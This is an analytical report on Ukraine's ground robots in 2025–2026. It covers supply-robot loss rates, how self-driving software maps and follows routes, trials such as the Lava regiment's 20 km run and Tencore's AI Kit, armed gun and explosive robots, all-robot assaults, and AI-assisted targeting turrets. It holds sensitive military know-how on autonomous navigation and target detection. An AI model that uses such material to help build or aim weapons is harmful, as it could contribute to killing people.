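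Supply runs must be much safer. If a supply robot had a 75 per cent chance of surviving each leg, it would return from only 56 per cent of its trips (0.75 × 0.75). A brigade making 1,500 trips a month would then lose more than 600 robots, about half the number the whole country received in an average month of 2025, and no brigade could sustain that. Supply robots probably survive more often because they stop at Ukrainian positions, and perhaps also because crews take fewer risks with a machine they want back.

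Kushnerov told LB.ua that a brigade that keeps its logistics more or less normal will lose at least one supply robot a day, and that 30 a month would be a good result. (The English text has "UAVs", but he is clearly talking about ground robots.) He did not say how many trips this covers, so the loss rate per trip is unknown. Thirty losses would be 2 per cent of 1,500 trips, but about half of the 61 missions that the average unit logged in May. The figure is more useful for supply planning, because it means a brigade needs roughly 360 new robots a year to replace its losses. Some brigades had received only two to five over the previous four or five months.

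A single rescue can use up far more robots. One soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days, and the Russians destroyed six robots sent to fetch him before a seventh brought him back. Bidochko describes a 64 km mission, while the Modern War Institute places the soldier 64 km inside Russian-held territory. The first version is much easier to believe, since the second would need a round trip of at least 128 km. Six losses in seven attempts is not typical, since people retell this story because the rescuers kept trying. But it shows how many robots commanders will lose to avoid sending a rescue team over the same ground.

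The monthly totals aren't enough to answer the question because they include only completed missions. If 31,398 missions succeeded in October, the number attempted could have been 33,000 or 45,000.

### What crews ask for first

Driving a robot takes nearly all of the operator's attention. After five hours, NC-13's three operators were still concentrating on their joysticks, and one was so busy with the controls that the navigator held his vape for him. A ground robot can end up in a ditch if its operator looks away for three seconds, whereas a sea drone's crew can let the autopilot hold the course while they watch.

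Self-driving should therefore appeal to these crews, and on the scanned route that Mukhina described, it left them free to watch for mines and drones. But in the spring of 2026, soldiers were complaining about more basic problems. Everything the state supplied in 2025 came without Starlink, Kushnerov said, "and without Starlink it simply doesn't work; it's rubbish". Units bought and installed the terminals themselves. They also had to add cameras because many robots lacked night vision. The 93rd Brigade designed its own control board to make its many models work alike.

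None of these soldiers directly said that better links mattered more than self-driving, and Pavlov spoke hopefully of manufacturers' work on computer vision and artificial intelligence. But units spent their own money and time on terminals, cameras and electronics, and that is better evidence of their priorities than general remarks about the future.

Putting a reliable link before self-driving software makes sense for a crew that needs its robot moving this week. A Starlink terminal makes an ordinary remote-controlled robot usable straight away. Even with self-driving software, most crews would still want a link to see whether the robot is stuck or to send it around a new crater. A good argument for software is that it could keep a robot moving through a patch of jamming where no driver can reach it, but in early 2026 few units had software they could trust to do that.

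Skilled workers other than drivers are also in short supply. Pavlov listed radio technicians, electrical engineers, mechanics and welders among the people his field lacks. The Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine’s ‘Future Force’ Interview Series* lists operators, technicians and planners as the people needed to use more robots. Kushnerov said a brigade's robot company would be doing well to have 10 per cent of its posts filled. A manufacturer of the Ravlyk robot told Euromaidan Press that ground-robot drivers, unlike FPV pilots, have no simulators to practise on.

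Self-driving would save the most labour if it let one person supervise several robots, whereas NC-13 needed an operator for each. That person would need to watch several video feeds at once and take over quickly when a robot got into trouble, which requires a better link than driving one robot does.

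## Ground robots that drive themselves

Software has driven some Ukrainian ground robots on supply missions since at least the summer of 2026. On the best-documented trip, near Kharkiv that October, a robot steered itself along 93 per cent of a 20 km route. But the commander behind that trip says software can handle only 20 to 30 per cent of typical routes. Soldiers have mostly used remote control even for the 105 self-driving vehicles that an American company sent to Ukraine. Steering along a known track is easier than dealing with craters, undergrowth and Russian drones, which cause most of the trouble and can all appear between trips.

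### Following a map or finding a way

Self-driving software on land can follow a route that someone mapped beforehand, or sense the ground ahead and choose a path as it goes. Many systems do some of both.

When a route is already mapped, the software has the position of every bend and ditch. It only has to locate the robot on the map and steer it along a stored line, much as a sea drone's autopilot follows a line between waypoints. The robot needs greater accuracy, though, because a ten-metre error that would be harmless at sea may put it in a ditch beside a farm track.

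To choose a path on the spot, the software typically divides the ground around the robot into small squares and gives each one a penalty, low for flat ground and high for rough ground. It rules out squares that contain a wall or a steep drop. The software then compares many short paths, picks the one with the lowest total penalty that still leads towards the next waypoint, drives the robot a short way along it and repeats the process, usually several times a second.

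This kind of software needs no earlier visit to the route, but its sensors cover only a short distance. A robot at 6 km/h moves 1.7 metres a second, so sensors that reach 15 metres ahead give it about nine seconds' warning, which is plenty for going around a crater. They can't detect that the track ends at a destroyed bridge half a kilometre further on. A person can see that on a satellite image before the robot leaves, so the software still works better with a route that a person has planned.

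### From a laser scan to a 3D map

The robot near Kharkiv used a map. According to 24 Канал's *Уперше український НРК з ШІ здійснив місію в бойових умовах* (2026), another robot first scanned the route with lidar, a sensor that fires pulses of laser light and times their reflections. The delay gives the distance to whatever reflected the pulse. For an object 30 metres away, it is 200 nanoseconds. Each reflection adds one point in a known direction, and together the points form a rough 3D picture of the surroundings.

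A single scan covers only the ground near the scanner, so the software has to join thousands of them. Two scans taken half a metre apart show mostly the same trees and banks from slightly different places. The software looks for the shift and rotation that line up the shared parts, which also show how far the scanner has moved. It then adds the new points to the map and repeats this with the next scan.

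Small errors in the joins add up. If the scanner's heading were off by a tenth of a degree the whole way, the map would drift sideways by about 1.7 metres per kilometre, or 35 metres over 20 km. Satellite positions can correct this where the signal is good. Some drift does little harm, because the second robot compares its surroundings only with the nearby part of the map. A map that bends slightly over several kilometres can still be accurate from one tree to the next.

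To turn the points into a road, the software has to separate the ground from whatever stands on it, find strips wide and level enough for the robot, and store a line through them.

The second robot then has to find its position in this map and keep track of it. It can estimate its movement by counting wheel turns and using inertial sensors, but wheels slip in mud. An error of 2 per cent of the distance travelled is 2 metres after 100 metres and 400 metres after 20 km. To correct the error, the robot usually keeps comparing its sensor readings with the map and moves its estimated position to wherever the two fit best.

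This can work without satellite navigation, which is an advantage over a sea drone in open water. It works best among buildings and scattered trees, because a bare field has few features to match. Beside a long, evenly planted tree line, the software can measure how far the robot is from the trees, but it can barely measure how far the robot has moved along them.

24 Канал mentions lidar on the scanning robot and cameras on the one that followed. The second robot may therefore have matched camera images against the laser map. This is harder than matching one laser scan against another because a single image doesn't record distances. The robot may also have used satellite navigation where a signal was available.

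### When shelling changes the ground

A new crater in the track rarely stops the robot from finding its position, because the trees and banks around the crater still match the map. Heavier shelling can cause problems if it flattens a row of houses that the software was using as landmarks. The software may then find no good match, or may accept a wrong one and steer the robot off the road. A cautious design would stop the robot and alert the operator when the match gets poor.

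More often, the problem is that the map shows firm ground where there is now a hole, and the robot's live sensors have to detect it. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026) reports that the Kharkiv robot's cameras recognised the road, its edges and obstacles as it drove, and that its software decided how to manoeuvre. Holes are harder to detect than walls or fallen trees because the cameras sit so low, which is also a problem for human drivers, and a mine may barely change the shape of the ground.

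Maps also go out of date as plants grow. Tall grass can look solid to a sensor, so the software may stop the robot when it could easily push through. If designers program the software to stop less often, the robot may drive into grass that hides a tree stump.

Scanning the route again solves these problems for a while, but it means sending another robot over ground that Russian drones watch. Crews who have just made a good map also have a reason to keep driving the same route, which is one of the habits that get robots destroyed. A unit could map several routes and alternate between them, but that would require more scanning. An aerial drone could scan the route faster and without risking a ground robot, though it would see little of a track under trees.

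### Twenty kilometres near Kharkiv

The Lava regiment, the drone regiment of the National Guard's Khartiia corps, carried out the October trip and announced it on 28 October 2026. The robot drove 18.6 km by itself, and an operator drove a 1.4 km section. These distances match both the 19 km in Militarnyi's headline and the "almost 20 km" in LB.ua's *Військові полку Лава вперше провели успішну місію НРК під керуванням штучного інтелекту* (2026).

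This is almost certainly the trip Mukhina described a month later, since the distance, the laser scan and the 3D map all match. The photograph with that article shows a robot from a different National Guard unit, the Argos company of the 2nd Shostka Regiment, so readers could mistakenly credit Argos with the mission. The same photograph had appeared with Mukhina's earlier article on the robot that carries 1.5 tons.

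The operator took over when the robot reached dense vegetation, according to InternetUA's *Понад 90% бойового маршруту на ШІ* (2026), which summarises a Radio Svoboda interview with Andrii Kopach, commander of Lava's ground-robot battalion. The technology came from the German company Apex.AI and the Ukrainian-Estonian company Farsight Vision. Operators could also adjust the route and set the speed for individual sections, so they could still influence the trip during the 93 per cent of the route that the robot drove without anyone steering.

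Kopach says this changes the operator's job from driver to dispatcher. While the software steers, the operator can watch for FPV drones, mines and ambushes, and take over if one appears.

In October, Kopach said the trial had confirmed that autonomous ground systems were ready for real combat conditions. By the end of November he sounded more cautious. InternetUA reported that, because of difficult terrain and barriers, the software could currently handle on average 20 to 30 per cent of typical routes. This could mean that it can drive about a quarter of the distance on a typical route, or that it can complete about a quarter of routes. "On average" fits the first reading better. Either way, Lava's 20 km route must have been much easier than most, which makes sense for a first trial, so the 93 per cent figure does not represent the software's normal performance.

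The gap between the two figures matters a great deal for Kopach's long-term goal of having one operator supervise several robots. Suppose each robot needs a driver for 7 per cent of the time, as on the October route if time is roughly proportional to distance. With five robots out, two or more would need a driver at the same moment only about 4 per cent of the time, so one person could probably cope. If the software can drive only a quarter of each route, each robot needs a driver for 75 per cent of the time. Even two robots would then both need one 56 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75), and the unit might as well keep two operators.

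The scan also takes work, so it saves effort only if the crew reuses the route. If a person drove the scanning robot, Lava's crew steered 20 km to make the map and another 1.4 km on the mission, slightly more than if they had steered the whole trip without a map. The map would therefore reduce their total steering from the second trip onwards. If the software could drive only a quarter of a 20 km route, it would save 5 km of steering per trip, and the crew would need four trips to make up for the scan, by which time the Russians may have noticed the route.

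Lava says the software lets the crew watch for threats, which requires live video, and makes the robot less dependent on a continuous link, including Starlink. Both benefits are possible on the same trip, but not at the same moment. If the link drops, the robot can keep moving, but the crew has no live video in which to watch for drones.

The regiment plans to try the system next in evacuations and later in combat missions. Stops are more dangerous in an evacuation than on a water delivery, because a robot that halts in front of tall grass leaves a wounded soldier in the open until an operator steps in.

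### The Lancers and their human drivers

The largest group of robots in Ukraine known to have self-driving software came from the American company Forterra. Its Lancer is a petrol-driven Polaris utility vehicle fitted with Forterra's AutoDrive software and communications system. Forterra (2026) said in July that it had delivered 105 of them under a US government programme. They had travelled more than 2,500 miles on more than 1,100 missions, carried 777,440 pounds and completed 52 casualty evacuations. They had been in Ukraine for nine months by then, according to The Next Web's *Over 100 US-built autonomous ATVs have been fighting in Ukraine* (2026).

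These totals sound large, but the averages are modest:

| | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 1,100 | about 10 per vehicle |
| Distance | 2,500 miles (4,020 km) | about 3.7 km per mission |
| Load | 777,440 pounds (353 tonnes) | about 320 kg per mission |

The average load was less than half of the Lancer's 750 kg capacity, but still more than most Ukrainian robots can carry. The average distance is surprisingly short, especially if it includes the way back. An official or manager interviewed in TWZ's *Inside the effort to build Ukraine's ground robot arsenal* said supply robots are needed in the last 10 to 15 km before the front line, and a round trip across that whole zone would be 20 to 30 km. Some trips could still have been that long, since a thousand trips of 2 km and a hundred of 20 km would together give almost the same average.

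Ten missions per vehicle in nine months is about one every 26 days. The Lowy Institute quotes a Ukrainian soldier whose unit used a single Termit robot for 18 trips in one month. That Termit was probably unusually busy, and some Lancers will have arrived later than others or been destroyed early. But price also limited how often the Lancers were used. The Next Web reported that they were too valuable for soldiers to use as freely as drones, and a soldier who praised them very highly said that losing a few had "hurt" and that the army needed cheaper ones.

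Forterra calls the Lancers autonomous in its announcement but doesn't say how many of the 2,500 miles the software drove. In combat zones, soldiers have mainly driven them by remote control. The same soldier explained that crews need to respond to enemy threats in real time, "which the autonomy doesn't know how to do yet".

Responding to a drone hovering at 50 metres is hard for a self-driving robot because path-finding software is built to deal with things on the ground that the robot might hit or fall into. Even if a camera recognises the drone, the right response depends on the situation. The robot could speed up, turn back, hide under trees or stand still in case the pilot hasn't seen it. A human driver can choose using what they know about the area and the cargo, though people also make mistakes, as an NC-13 operator did by backing up towards the other robots.

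Forterra is working on combining conventional robotics with generative AI, which could let vehicles react to a wider range of situations. Until something like that works, the arrangement on Lava's trip, where software steered while a person watched for the enemy, looks like the best answer to the soldier's complaint. That arrangement needs a good communications link, as the Lancers did. Adding a Starlink antenna made the Lancers useful in practice, but it would have mattered much less if they had really been driving themselves.

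### The AI Kit and the lost link

Tencore, the Ukrainian company that makes the Termit, designed its self-driving module, the AI Kit, mainly for when a robot loses its link to the operator. If jamming or terrain cuts the link, the robot can continue along its route or return to base, according to InternetUA's *Українська Tencore створила екосистему наземних дронів і представила модуль автономного керування* (2026). Tencore's chief executive, Maksym Vasylichenko, said in an interview for Militarnyi's *TENCORE's Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs* (2026) that the robot detects when it has lost both its signal and its position data. It then carries out actions that Tencore or the crew programmed in advance, because nobody can predict where on the route the link will fail.

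Without satellite positions, the robot has to track its movement with its own sensors, and its errors grow as they do for any robot that counts wheel turns. Going back is probably easier than continuing, because the robot drove that path a short time ago, when it was passable, and the software can have a record of it. Continuing means crossing ground the robot has not yet seen. For a supply robot, the worst outcome of either choice is usually the loss of the robot and its load, but an armed robot raises harder questions.

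The kit's first combat mission took place in the summer of 2026. Vasylichenko said that Tencore kept it quiet to avoid warning the Russians, and that the robot covered the required distance. By November the company had delivered more than 20 kits, all to combat units, and had another 210 scheduled for delivery.

He also said that the commander of a drone regiment had told Tencore in an audio message that, by the commander's own statistics, the kit had already helped save more than 30 per cent of the "assets", presumably ground robots. This could mean that losses fell by more than 30 per cent, or that more than 30 per cent of the robots that lost their link still returned.

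To show that the kit reduces losses, the commander would need to compare losses per trip for robots with and without it, in the same unit and on similar routes in the same weeks. The comparison has to be per trip because a robot that makes fewer trips has fewer chances to be lost. Jamming and drone activity change from month to month, so a difference between spring and autumn could be due to a quieter front. The kit would look better than it is if crews put it on their best robots or sent those robots on easier routes, and worse if they saved it for the most heavily jammed routes.

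The numbers are also small, because the whole army had just over 20 kits and one regiment can't have had many of them. If the regiment compared 20 robots that had the kit with 20 that didn't, and lost 7 of the first group and 10 of the second, losses would be 30 per cent lower with the kit. But even if the kit had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large in its favour about one time in five.

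A real effect of this size is still plausible. The AI Kit can't stop a drone, but some of the losses that crews blame on drones probably happened because a broken link left the robot standing in the open. The kit could prevent those losses by keeping the robot moving.

*Sheet X*, a page on a personal website and therefore a weak source, says that a typical supply robot costs 15,000 to 20,000 dollars and survives seven or eight missions. If the chance of losing the robot is about 1 in 7.5 on each mission, cutting that chance by 30 per cent with the kits would raise its average life to nearly 11 missions. A brigade that loses 30 robots a month would lose nine fewer, saving 135,000 to 180,000 dollars before the cost of the kits.

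### Seventeen hours with the Achilles brigade

The longest reported trip with the AI Kit lasted 17 hours. The Achilles brigade, a Ukrainian drone unit, ran the trip, and Tencore published a video about it. Katola (2026) reported on 2 December, in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, that the maker called it the world's first such operation.

That title could belong to any of several missions. Vasylichenko had called the summer mission "possibly the first of its kind in the world", and 24 Канал described Lava's October trip as the first of its kind in combat. The Achilles route may even be the summer mission under another name, since Tencore named no unit when it first spoke about the summer mission. Vasylichenko mentioned the commander of a regiment, and Achilles is a brigade, which suggests the missions are different. But units grow and change their titles, and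 the English word may be imprecise. If the two are the same mission, there is one less piece of evidence that the kit works.

The Achilles mission lasted 17 hours, more than three times as long as the average trip by the Termit that made 18 trips in a month, which spent 88.5 hours on the move, or just under five hours per trip. The duration doesn't show how far the Achilles robots went. They would have covered 34 km at 2 km/h, the average speed of the Bizon that fetched a casualty near Pokrovsk, or about 100 km at a steady 6 km/h, which seems too far for a supply trip at the front. They probably stopped for long periods, either to let drones pass or to save the battery.

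If the software did most of the steering, it saved a lot of labour. No one can steer for 17 hours without a break, so a remotely driven mission of this length would need at least two or three shifts of drivers. The claim would be much stronger if it included the share of the distance that the robot drove without anyone steering, as Lava's did.

### Self-driving trucks

In July 2026 the German company Quantum Systems announced a contract to supply Ukraine's National Guard with 10 of its Mandrill ground robots and 10 Zetros trucks fitted with its Mosaic Ground Autonomy Kit. The company gave no delivery dates (Rozouvan, 2026, *Quantum Systems to deliver UGVs and unmanned trucks to Ukraine's National Guard*). A company vice-president described the order as a chance to "validate" the vehicles under frontline conditions, so it is best seen as a trial.

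The trucks are the more promising of the two. People still drive trucks to the distribution points in the rear. The roads there are wider, smoother and less heavily shelled than the tracks near the front, so a map of them should stay accurate for longer. The kit also supports convoys. In many convoy systems, a person drives the first truck and the others follow it, which is much easier to automate than finding a route. But heavy trucks are big targets, and Russian drones reach further behind the front than they used to.

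The Mandrill carries more than 750 kg and has a claimed top speed of 100 km/h. Speed is a good defence against drones, but it makes self-driving harder. At 100 km/h the vehicle needs about 80 metres to stop, assuming it can brake at half the acceleration of gravity on a dirt road. Its sensors would have to recognise a crater from further away than that. On an unfamiliar track, the vehicle would have to drive itself far more slowly or rely on a day-old map still being correct.

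### How many robots can drive themselves

These accounts cover about 130 vehicles that units already have: 105 Lancers, a few of which the Russians have destroyed, just over 20 AI Kits and the robot that Lava tested. That is about 0.35 per cent of the roughly 37,000 ground robots that Ukraine received in 2025 or ordered in the first seven months of 2026. Adding the 210 planned AI Kits and the 20 vehicles from Quantum Systems brings the total to about 360, or 1 per cent.

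The true share of robots that can drive themselves is probably higher, because some makers build the software in. The page title of РБК-Україна's interview *Роботи будуть вивозити НРК на бойові задачі* (2026) says that UGV Robotics' ground robots have a built-in autopilot. TWZ's interview puts the industry at 280 companies and 550 models, compared with 40 and 200 in Kuzio's survey. Other models surely have something similar. If even one popular model could drive itself, the share could rise to several per cent. But on a cheap robot, "autopilot" may only mean following satellite waypoints, which fails when the Russians jam the signal.

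On active parts of the front, these robots typically survive only three or four missions, according to InternetUA. *Sheet X* gives a figure of seven or eight. Neither figure can be right for the whole country, because Ukraine was ordering only about 3,100 robots a month. October's 31,398 completed missions would have used up about 9,000 robots at three or four missions each, or about 4,200 at seven or eight. An average of around ten missions per robot fits the orders better, and it is plausible because many supply routes are quieter than the ones Kopach had in mind.

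If each of the 210 new AI Kits lasted ten missions before it was destroyed with its robot, the kits would cover about 2,100 trips, or 7 per cent of the missions that Ukrainian units completed in October alone. Some of the first 20 kits have probably been lost already. Tencore would therefore have to deliver hundreds of kits every month before self-driving robots made up a large part of the supply traffic.

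The share of trips on which software drives must be even smaller. The Lancers make up most of the 130 vehicles, and their crews mainly drive them by hand. The AI Kit's main function starts only when the link fails, so on a trip with a good connection the operator may steer the whole way.

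## Armed ground robots and assaults on positions

Self-driving software has so far gone mostly into supply robots. In nearly every detailed account of an armed robot in combat, a person drove it, and in the best-documented cases a person also fired the weapon. Headlines have also made some of the best-known robot assaults seem larger or more recent than they were.

### Gun carriers and explosive carriers

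The Lowy Institute describes how a gun carrier can drive up to a Russian dugout, open fire and withdraw. *Ukraine’s hobbit-named robot fired on targets up to 1.3 km away* (Vivdych, 2026) reports on the Frodo, which its maker built to "hit and run". If a target is doubtful, the operator can hold fire and bring the robot home with little lost. The Frodo had earlier appeared carrying a wounded soldier, so the model name alone doesn't show whether a robot is armed.

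A ground robot that carries explosives to a target is destroyed in the strike. NC-13, the strike unit of the 3rd Assault Brigade, has used the Targan, which carries 30 kg of explosives, and the Hyena, which carries 20 kg. The operator can call off the attack at the last moment, but a robot that has spent hours driving to a bunker may not have enough battery to return. As with a Magura low on fuel, this gives the operator a reason to go through with the strike.

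NC-13 began dropping explosive robots from bomber drones in autumn 2026, according to *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* (Tucha, 2026). The bomber presumably carries the robot over much of the mud and craters, which shortens the operator's drive and removes part of the journey where self-driving software would have been useful.

Some missions fit neither type. NC-13's deputy commander told Reuters that his unit had loaded three bombs onto a trailer, pulled it onto a bridge that the Russians used for supplies, and blown up the bridge (The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*). The robot delivered the bombs, and the explosion was a separate step, as in the SBU's account of the 2025 attack on the Crimean Bridge.

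### Thirty drones near Lyptsi

The Khartiia Brigade carried out the first known all-robot assault in December 2024, near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv. Its spokesman announced it on national television on 20 December, according to The Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones*. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment* (2024) noted that the spokesman did not say when the attack took place or which positions it destroyed.

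*Inside the first ever all-drone assault by Ukraine* (Mak, Matviienko and Lastovyria, 2025) later reported details from officers of the brigade. The attack took place at dawn in the first week of December and involved around 30 drones. About half a dozen were ground robots with explosives or machine guns. FPV drones and larger bombers attacked from the air, while other aircraft flew surveillance.

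Each machine had its own pilot, and the machines did not coordinate among themselves. The pilots sat in different places and watched a shared video feed. They had rehearsed the assault three times. Fewer than 100 soldiers took part, including planners and support staff, which is roughly three people per drone. The fighting lasted an hour or two.

Mud hindered the robots more than Russian forces did. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Conducts the First-Ever Assault Done Exclusively with Drones* quotes a sergeant who said that one explosive robot got stuck on the way to its target and a gun robot got stuck on the way back. Mak and colleagues mention only one stuck robot, which the brigade recovered.

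Infantry rushed in to secure the positions as soon as the ground robots had finished, so the assault was "all-robot" only until that point. The brigade's video shows Russian drones and mortars attacking the robots, which is good evidence that the fight happened. The claims about the number of drones, the damage and the intercepted Russian messages about panic rest on statements by Khartiia's officers.

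### One surrender, announced twice

In July 2025, NC-13 attacked a fortified dugout in the Kharkiv region that had withstood two assaults by neighbouring units. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* reports that explosive robots and FPV drones carried out the attack.

The brigade later gave more detail in dev.ua's *The world's first robotic assault*. It had sent four Targans. The first blew up the entrance, driving the surviving Russians inside. The second drove up to the dugout and stopped. The Russians wrote on cardboard that they were surrendering and held it up to the robot's camera and an aerial drone. Aerial drones then guided two prisoners to the Ukrainian lines, and infantry occupied the area 15 to 20 minutes later without firing a shot.

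NC-13's commander, Mykola "Makar" Zinkevych, said in *The Winner is Not the One Who Invented the Technology* (Liuksikov, 2025) that the task had only been to prepare the ground for an infantry attack. The capture was lucky, and it also depended on someone watching the video, because the second robot had reached the dugout and could have detonated its explosives.

Nine months later, on 13 April 2026, President Zelensky said in an address for arms makers that unmanned platforms alone had taken an enemy position for the first time in the war (President of Ukraine's *Every New Ukrainian Development Shortens the Distance to Peace* (2026)). He gave no place or date, and many people took him to mean a new operation. RAND's headline, for example, was that robots had "just" captured a position. Analysts quoted in The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots*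 (2026) said that the statement was mainly PR and that the position was probably small.

The position was almost certainly the dugout from July 2025. The brigade's press service told dev.ua that it was, and The Independent's *Russian soldiers surrendered to Ukrainian assault using only unmanned robots, says Zelensky* (2026) also linked the speech to the previous year's Kharkiv operation. A list of robot assaults with separate entries for July 2025 and April 2026 therefore counts the same two prisoners twice.

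404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* suggests that Zelensky meant a Khartiia operation north of Kharkiv in "December last year", which would be 2025. The brigade, month and area all match the Lyptsi assault of 2024, so the year may be a mistake. Khartiia's robot platoon and the company that NC-13 came from have both used the name "Deus Ex Machina", which adds to the confusion.

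The brigade's video is good evidence of the surrender. The brigade is the only source for the two failed assaults, the number of robots and the infantry's arrival without casualties. Reports also disagree about whether the soldiers surrendered to a ground robot. The Lowy Institute describes the surrender of three Russians near Lyman in January 2026 as the first to a ground robot, perhaps because aerial drones led the prisoners away in July 2025.

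### Forty-five days at a crossroads

NC-13's other famous mission used the Droid TW 12.7, a robot armed with a heavy machine gun. *Our terminator* (2025), from the army's news agency ArmyInform, said the robot spent 45 consecutive days on combat duty and stopped every Russian attempt to break through. In Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026), a spokesperson said the robot had defended a "key intersection under constant adversary attack".

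The robot left its position every two days for servicing, according to Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought off*. Servicing took four hours at first, and two after the unit bought spare batteries. That alone would have kept the robot away for about 8 per cent of the time (4 hours in 48), and later about 4 per cent, not counting the drive. Zinkevych also said that the robot served several positions, moving when a command and observation post asked for it.

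In another interview, he said that the robot drove forward each day and withdrew to cover each evening, according to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*. The two accounts are compatible if the robot hid nearby at night and went back for servicing every second day. But a robot that leaves every evening does not do the same job as soldiers who sleep in the trench, and somebody or something else must have watched the crossroads at night.

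Business Insider dates the mission to December 2025, but Washington Technology dates it to the summer. Summer or early autumn is much more likely, because Zinkevych told Tucha that the mission came before his platoon grew into a separate unit, and the army released the video in December. The operator's distance is also uncertain. Washington Technology puts it at about 10 km, while Business Insider reports that the crew that serviced the robot sheltered 4 km from the front.

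The claim of no Ukrainian losses is easy to believe, since only the robot was at the position. The claim that no attack got through is harder to assess because the unit has not given the number or size of the attacks, and the video shows the robot firing at something outside the frame.

### From detection to the trigger

Aerial drones detected threats on this mission. The spokesperson told Washington Technology that the drones watched the area continuously and sent back what they saw. "Once a threat was confirmed," the operator received a signal and fired. The spokesperson did not say who confirmed the threat, but it was probably people at the observation post that requested the robot. A person may therefore have chosen the target before the operator saw it through the robot's camera.

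DevDroid, which makes the robot, has since described software that takes over some of the work of watching for targets. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian DevDroid Deploys AI-Driven Target Detection for UGV Platforms* describes three cameras. The main daytime camera can detect people at up to 1,000 metres. A thermal camera detects them at 600 to 700 metres, depending on the weather, and a wide-angle camera shows the operator what is in front of the robot. These ranges are the company's figures.

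DevDroid trained the software on a large amount of combat footage. One mode alerts the operator when anything in the picture moves, and another looks for people. The software can also look for vehicles. The movement alert helps a tired operator watching an empty road, though it presumably also reacts to dogs and branches.

Detecting a person is much easier than deciding whether to shoot. Suppose the camera's image is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 5 degrees (assumed values, since DevDroid has not published them). A person 1.8 metres tall at 1,000 metres would span about 0.1 degrees, or 40 pixels, which may be enough to recognise a human shape. A piece of cardboard 30 cm wide would span only six or seven pixels, too few to read a message on it. In a wide-angle image covering 60 degrees, the person would be about three pixels tall.

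At long range, the software would therefore mark an attacking soldier and one trying to surrender in much the same way. Neither the software nor an operator can tell from a few dozen pixels whether a man in muddy clothes is a Russian soldier, a Ukrainian soldier or a civilian. The operator, however, may know where the Ukrainian patrols are and can wait for a closer look.

After detection and confirmation, someone has to aim the gun. DevDroid does not describe these cameras as turning or firing it. Zinkevych said that training a machine gunner to work remotely is harder than training an ordinary one because the turret's software has quirks. This suggests that the software does some of the work but the gunner still has plenty to do.

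Reuters provides the best evidence on firing, because its reporters saw it happen. At NC-13's command centre in the Kharkiv region, they watched operators with handheld controllers spray a tree line with a robot's machine gun, using a black-and-white video feed. The operators decided to shoot, but they may not have seen anyone to identify, because this was suppressive fire, which is aimed at an area where the enemy may be hiding.

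*Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes an attack near Dobropillya with the same division of work. Drone operators used two gun robots and three aerial drones to kill five Russian soldiers who had slipped behind Ukrainian lines and hidden in small buildings. In July 2026, RBC-Ukraine reported a similar attack, in which the 33rd Assault Regiment used a Droid TW 12.7 and aerial drones to destroy a position.

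Steering an explosive robot or boat also aims it, so the only decision left is to detonate it. That decision still mattered in July 2025, because the second Targan did not explode.

### Turrets for infantry and turrets for drones

In August 2026, frontline units were testing a cheaper gun robot with two Kalashnikov assault rifles on a turret. *Frontline units test new robotic turrets armed with assault rifles* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) says the turret is meant for attack and defence against enemy infantry and can also be mounted on other wheeled and tracked robots.

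However, the only confirmed use the ministry mentions was by the SBU's Special Operations Center "A", which used the turrets against ambush drones. These drones typically sit beside a road and wait for something to pass. 24 Канал also reported good results against infantry, but the ministry's announcement contains no such case.

24 Канал calls the turrets remotely controlled, and the ministry doesn't describe automatic detection, aiming or firing. On the available evidence, an operator finds the target on a camera, identifies it, turns the turret and fires. Software may help with aiming, as on many remote weapon stations, but neither the ministry nor 24 Канал mentions it.

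Ukraine has another kind of turret that automates much more. By October 2026 it had a dozen in place, each with cameras to spot Russian drones and an "AI-controlled" machine gun to shoot them down, according to CNA's *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones* (2026). Defense Express' *Ukraine's Automated Turrets Using AI Have Shot Down russian Geran-5 Jet-Powered Drones* reports that the turrets have hit even jet-powered drones.

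Software in these guns detects the target and controls the aim. "AI-controlled" could also mean that the gun fires by itself, or that a person approves each engagement and the gun does the rest. Target speed is a good reason to automate. A jet drone flying at an assumed 500 km/h crosses a kilometre in about seven seconds, which leaves a person little time to find it, aim and shoot. A soldier takes several minutes to run the same distance.

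These turrets are for air defence, and nothing in the reports suggests that they drive to a position or shoot at people. Headlines about "robot guns" make them easy to confuse with the Kalashnikov turrets, which operators appear to fire at targets that include people. The Sea Baby's gun mount, which is claimed to recognise targets, falls somewhere between the two.

### Are robots replacing infantry?

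Ukraine's shortage of infantry gives it a strong reason to want armed ground robots. Livingstone (2026) reported in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that frontline units often had only 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised soldiers, and that in some sectors at most 12 fighters held 5 to 10 km of front. That is at best about one person for every 400 to 800 metres. She concluded that Ukraine was in many cases replacing infantry with drones, ground robots, sensors, minefields and artillery.

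Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the 3rd Army Corps, wants robots to replace about a third of its frontline troops by the end of 2026. NC-13, a unit in the corps, runs operations almost every day, according to its deputy commander. Other units have followed. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine clears Russian position near Kupiansk using only robots* describes another attack without infantry, and Euromaidan Press (2026) reports that gun robots counterattack Russian infiltrators and patrol roads between the lines.

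One argument against replacement is that few ground robots are used in combat. A co-founder of Tencore, which has delivered more than 4,000 ground robots, said in July 2026 that "a very small number" of them had combat roles, though combat missions were growing every month (Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*). Tencore sells armed versions, so it has no obvious reason to understate their use. His remark fits the 3rd Assault Brigade's figures, in which combat made up about 2 per cent of robot tasks.

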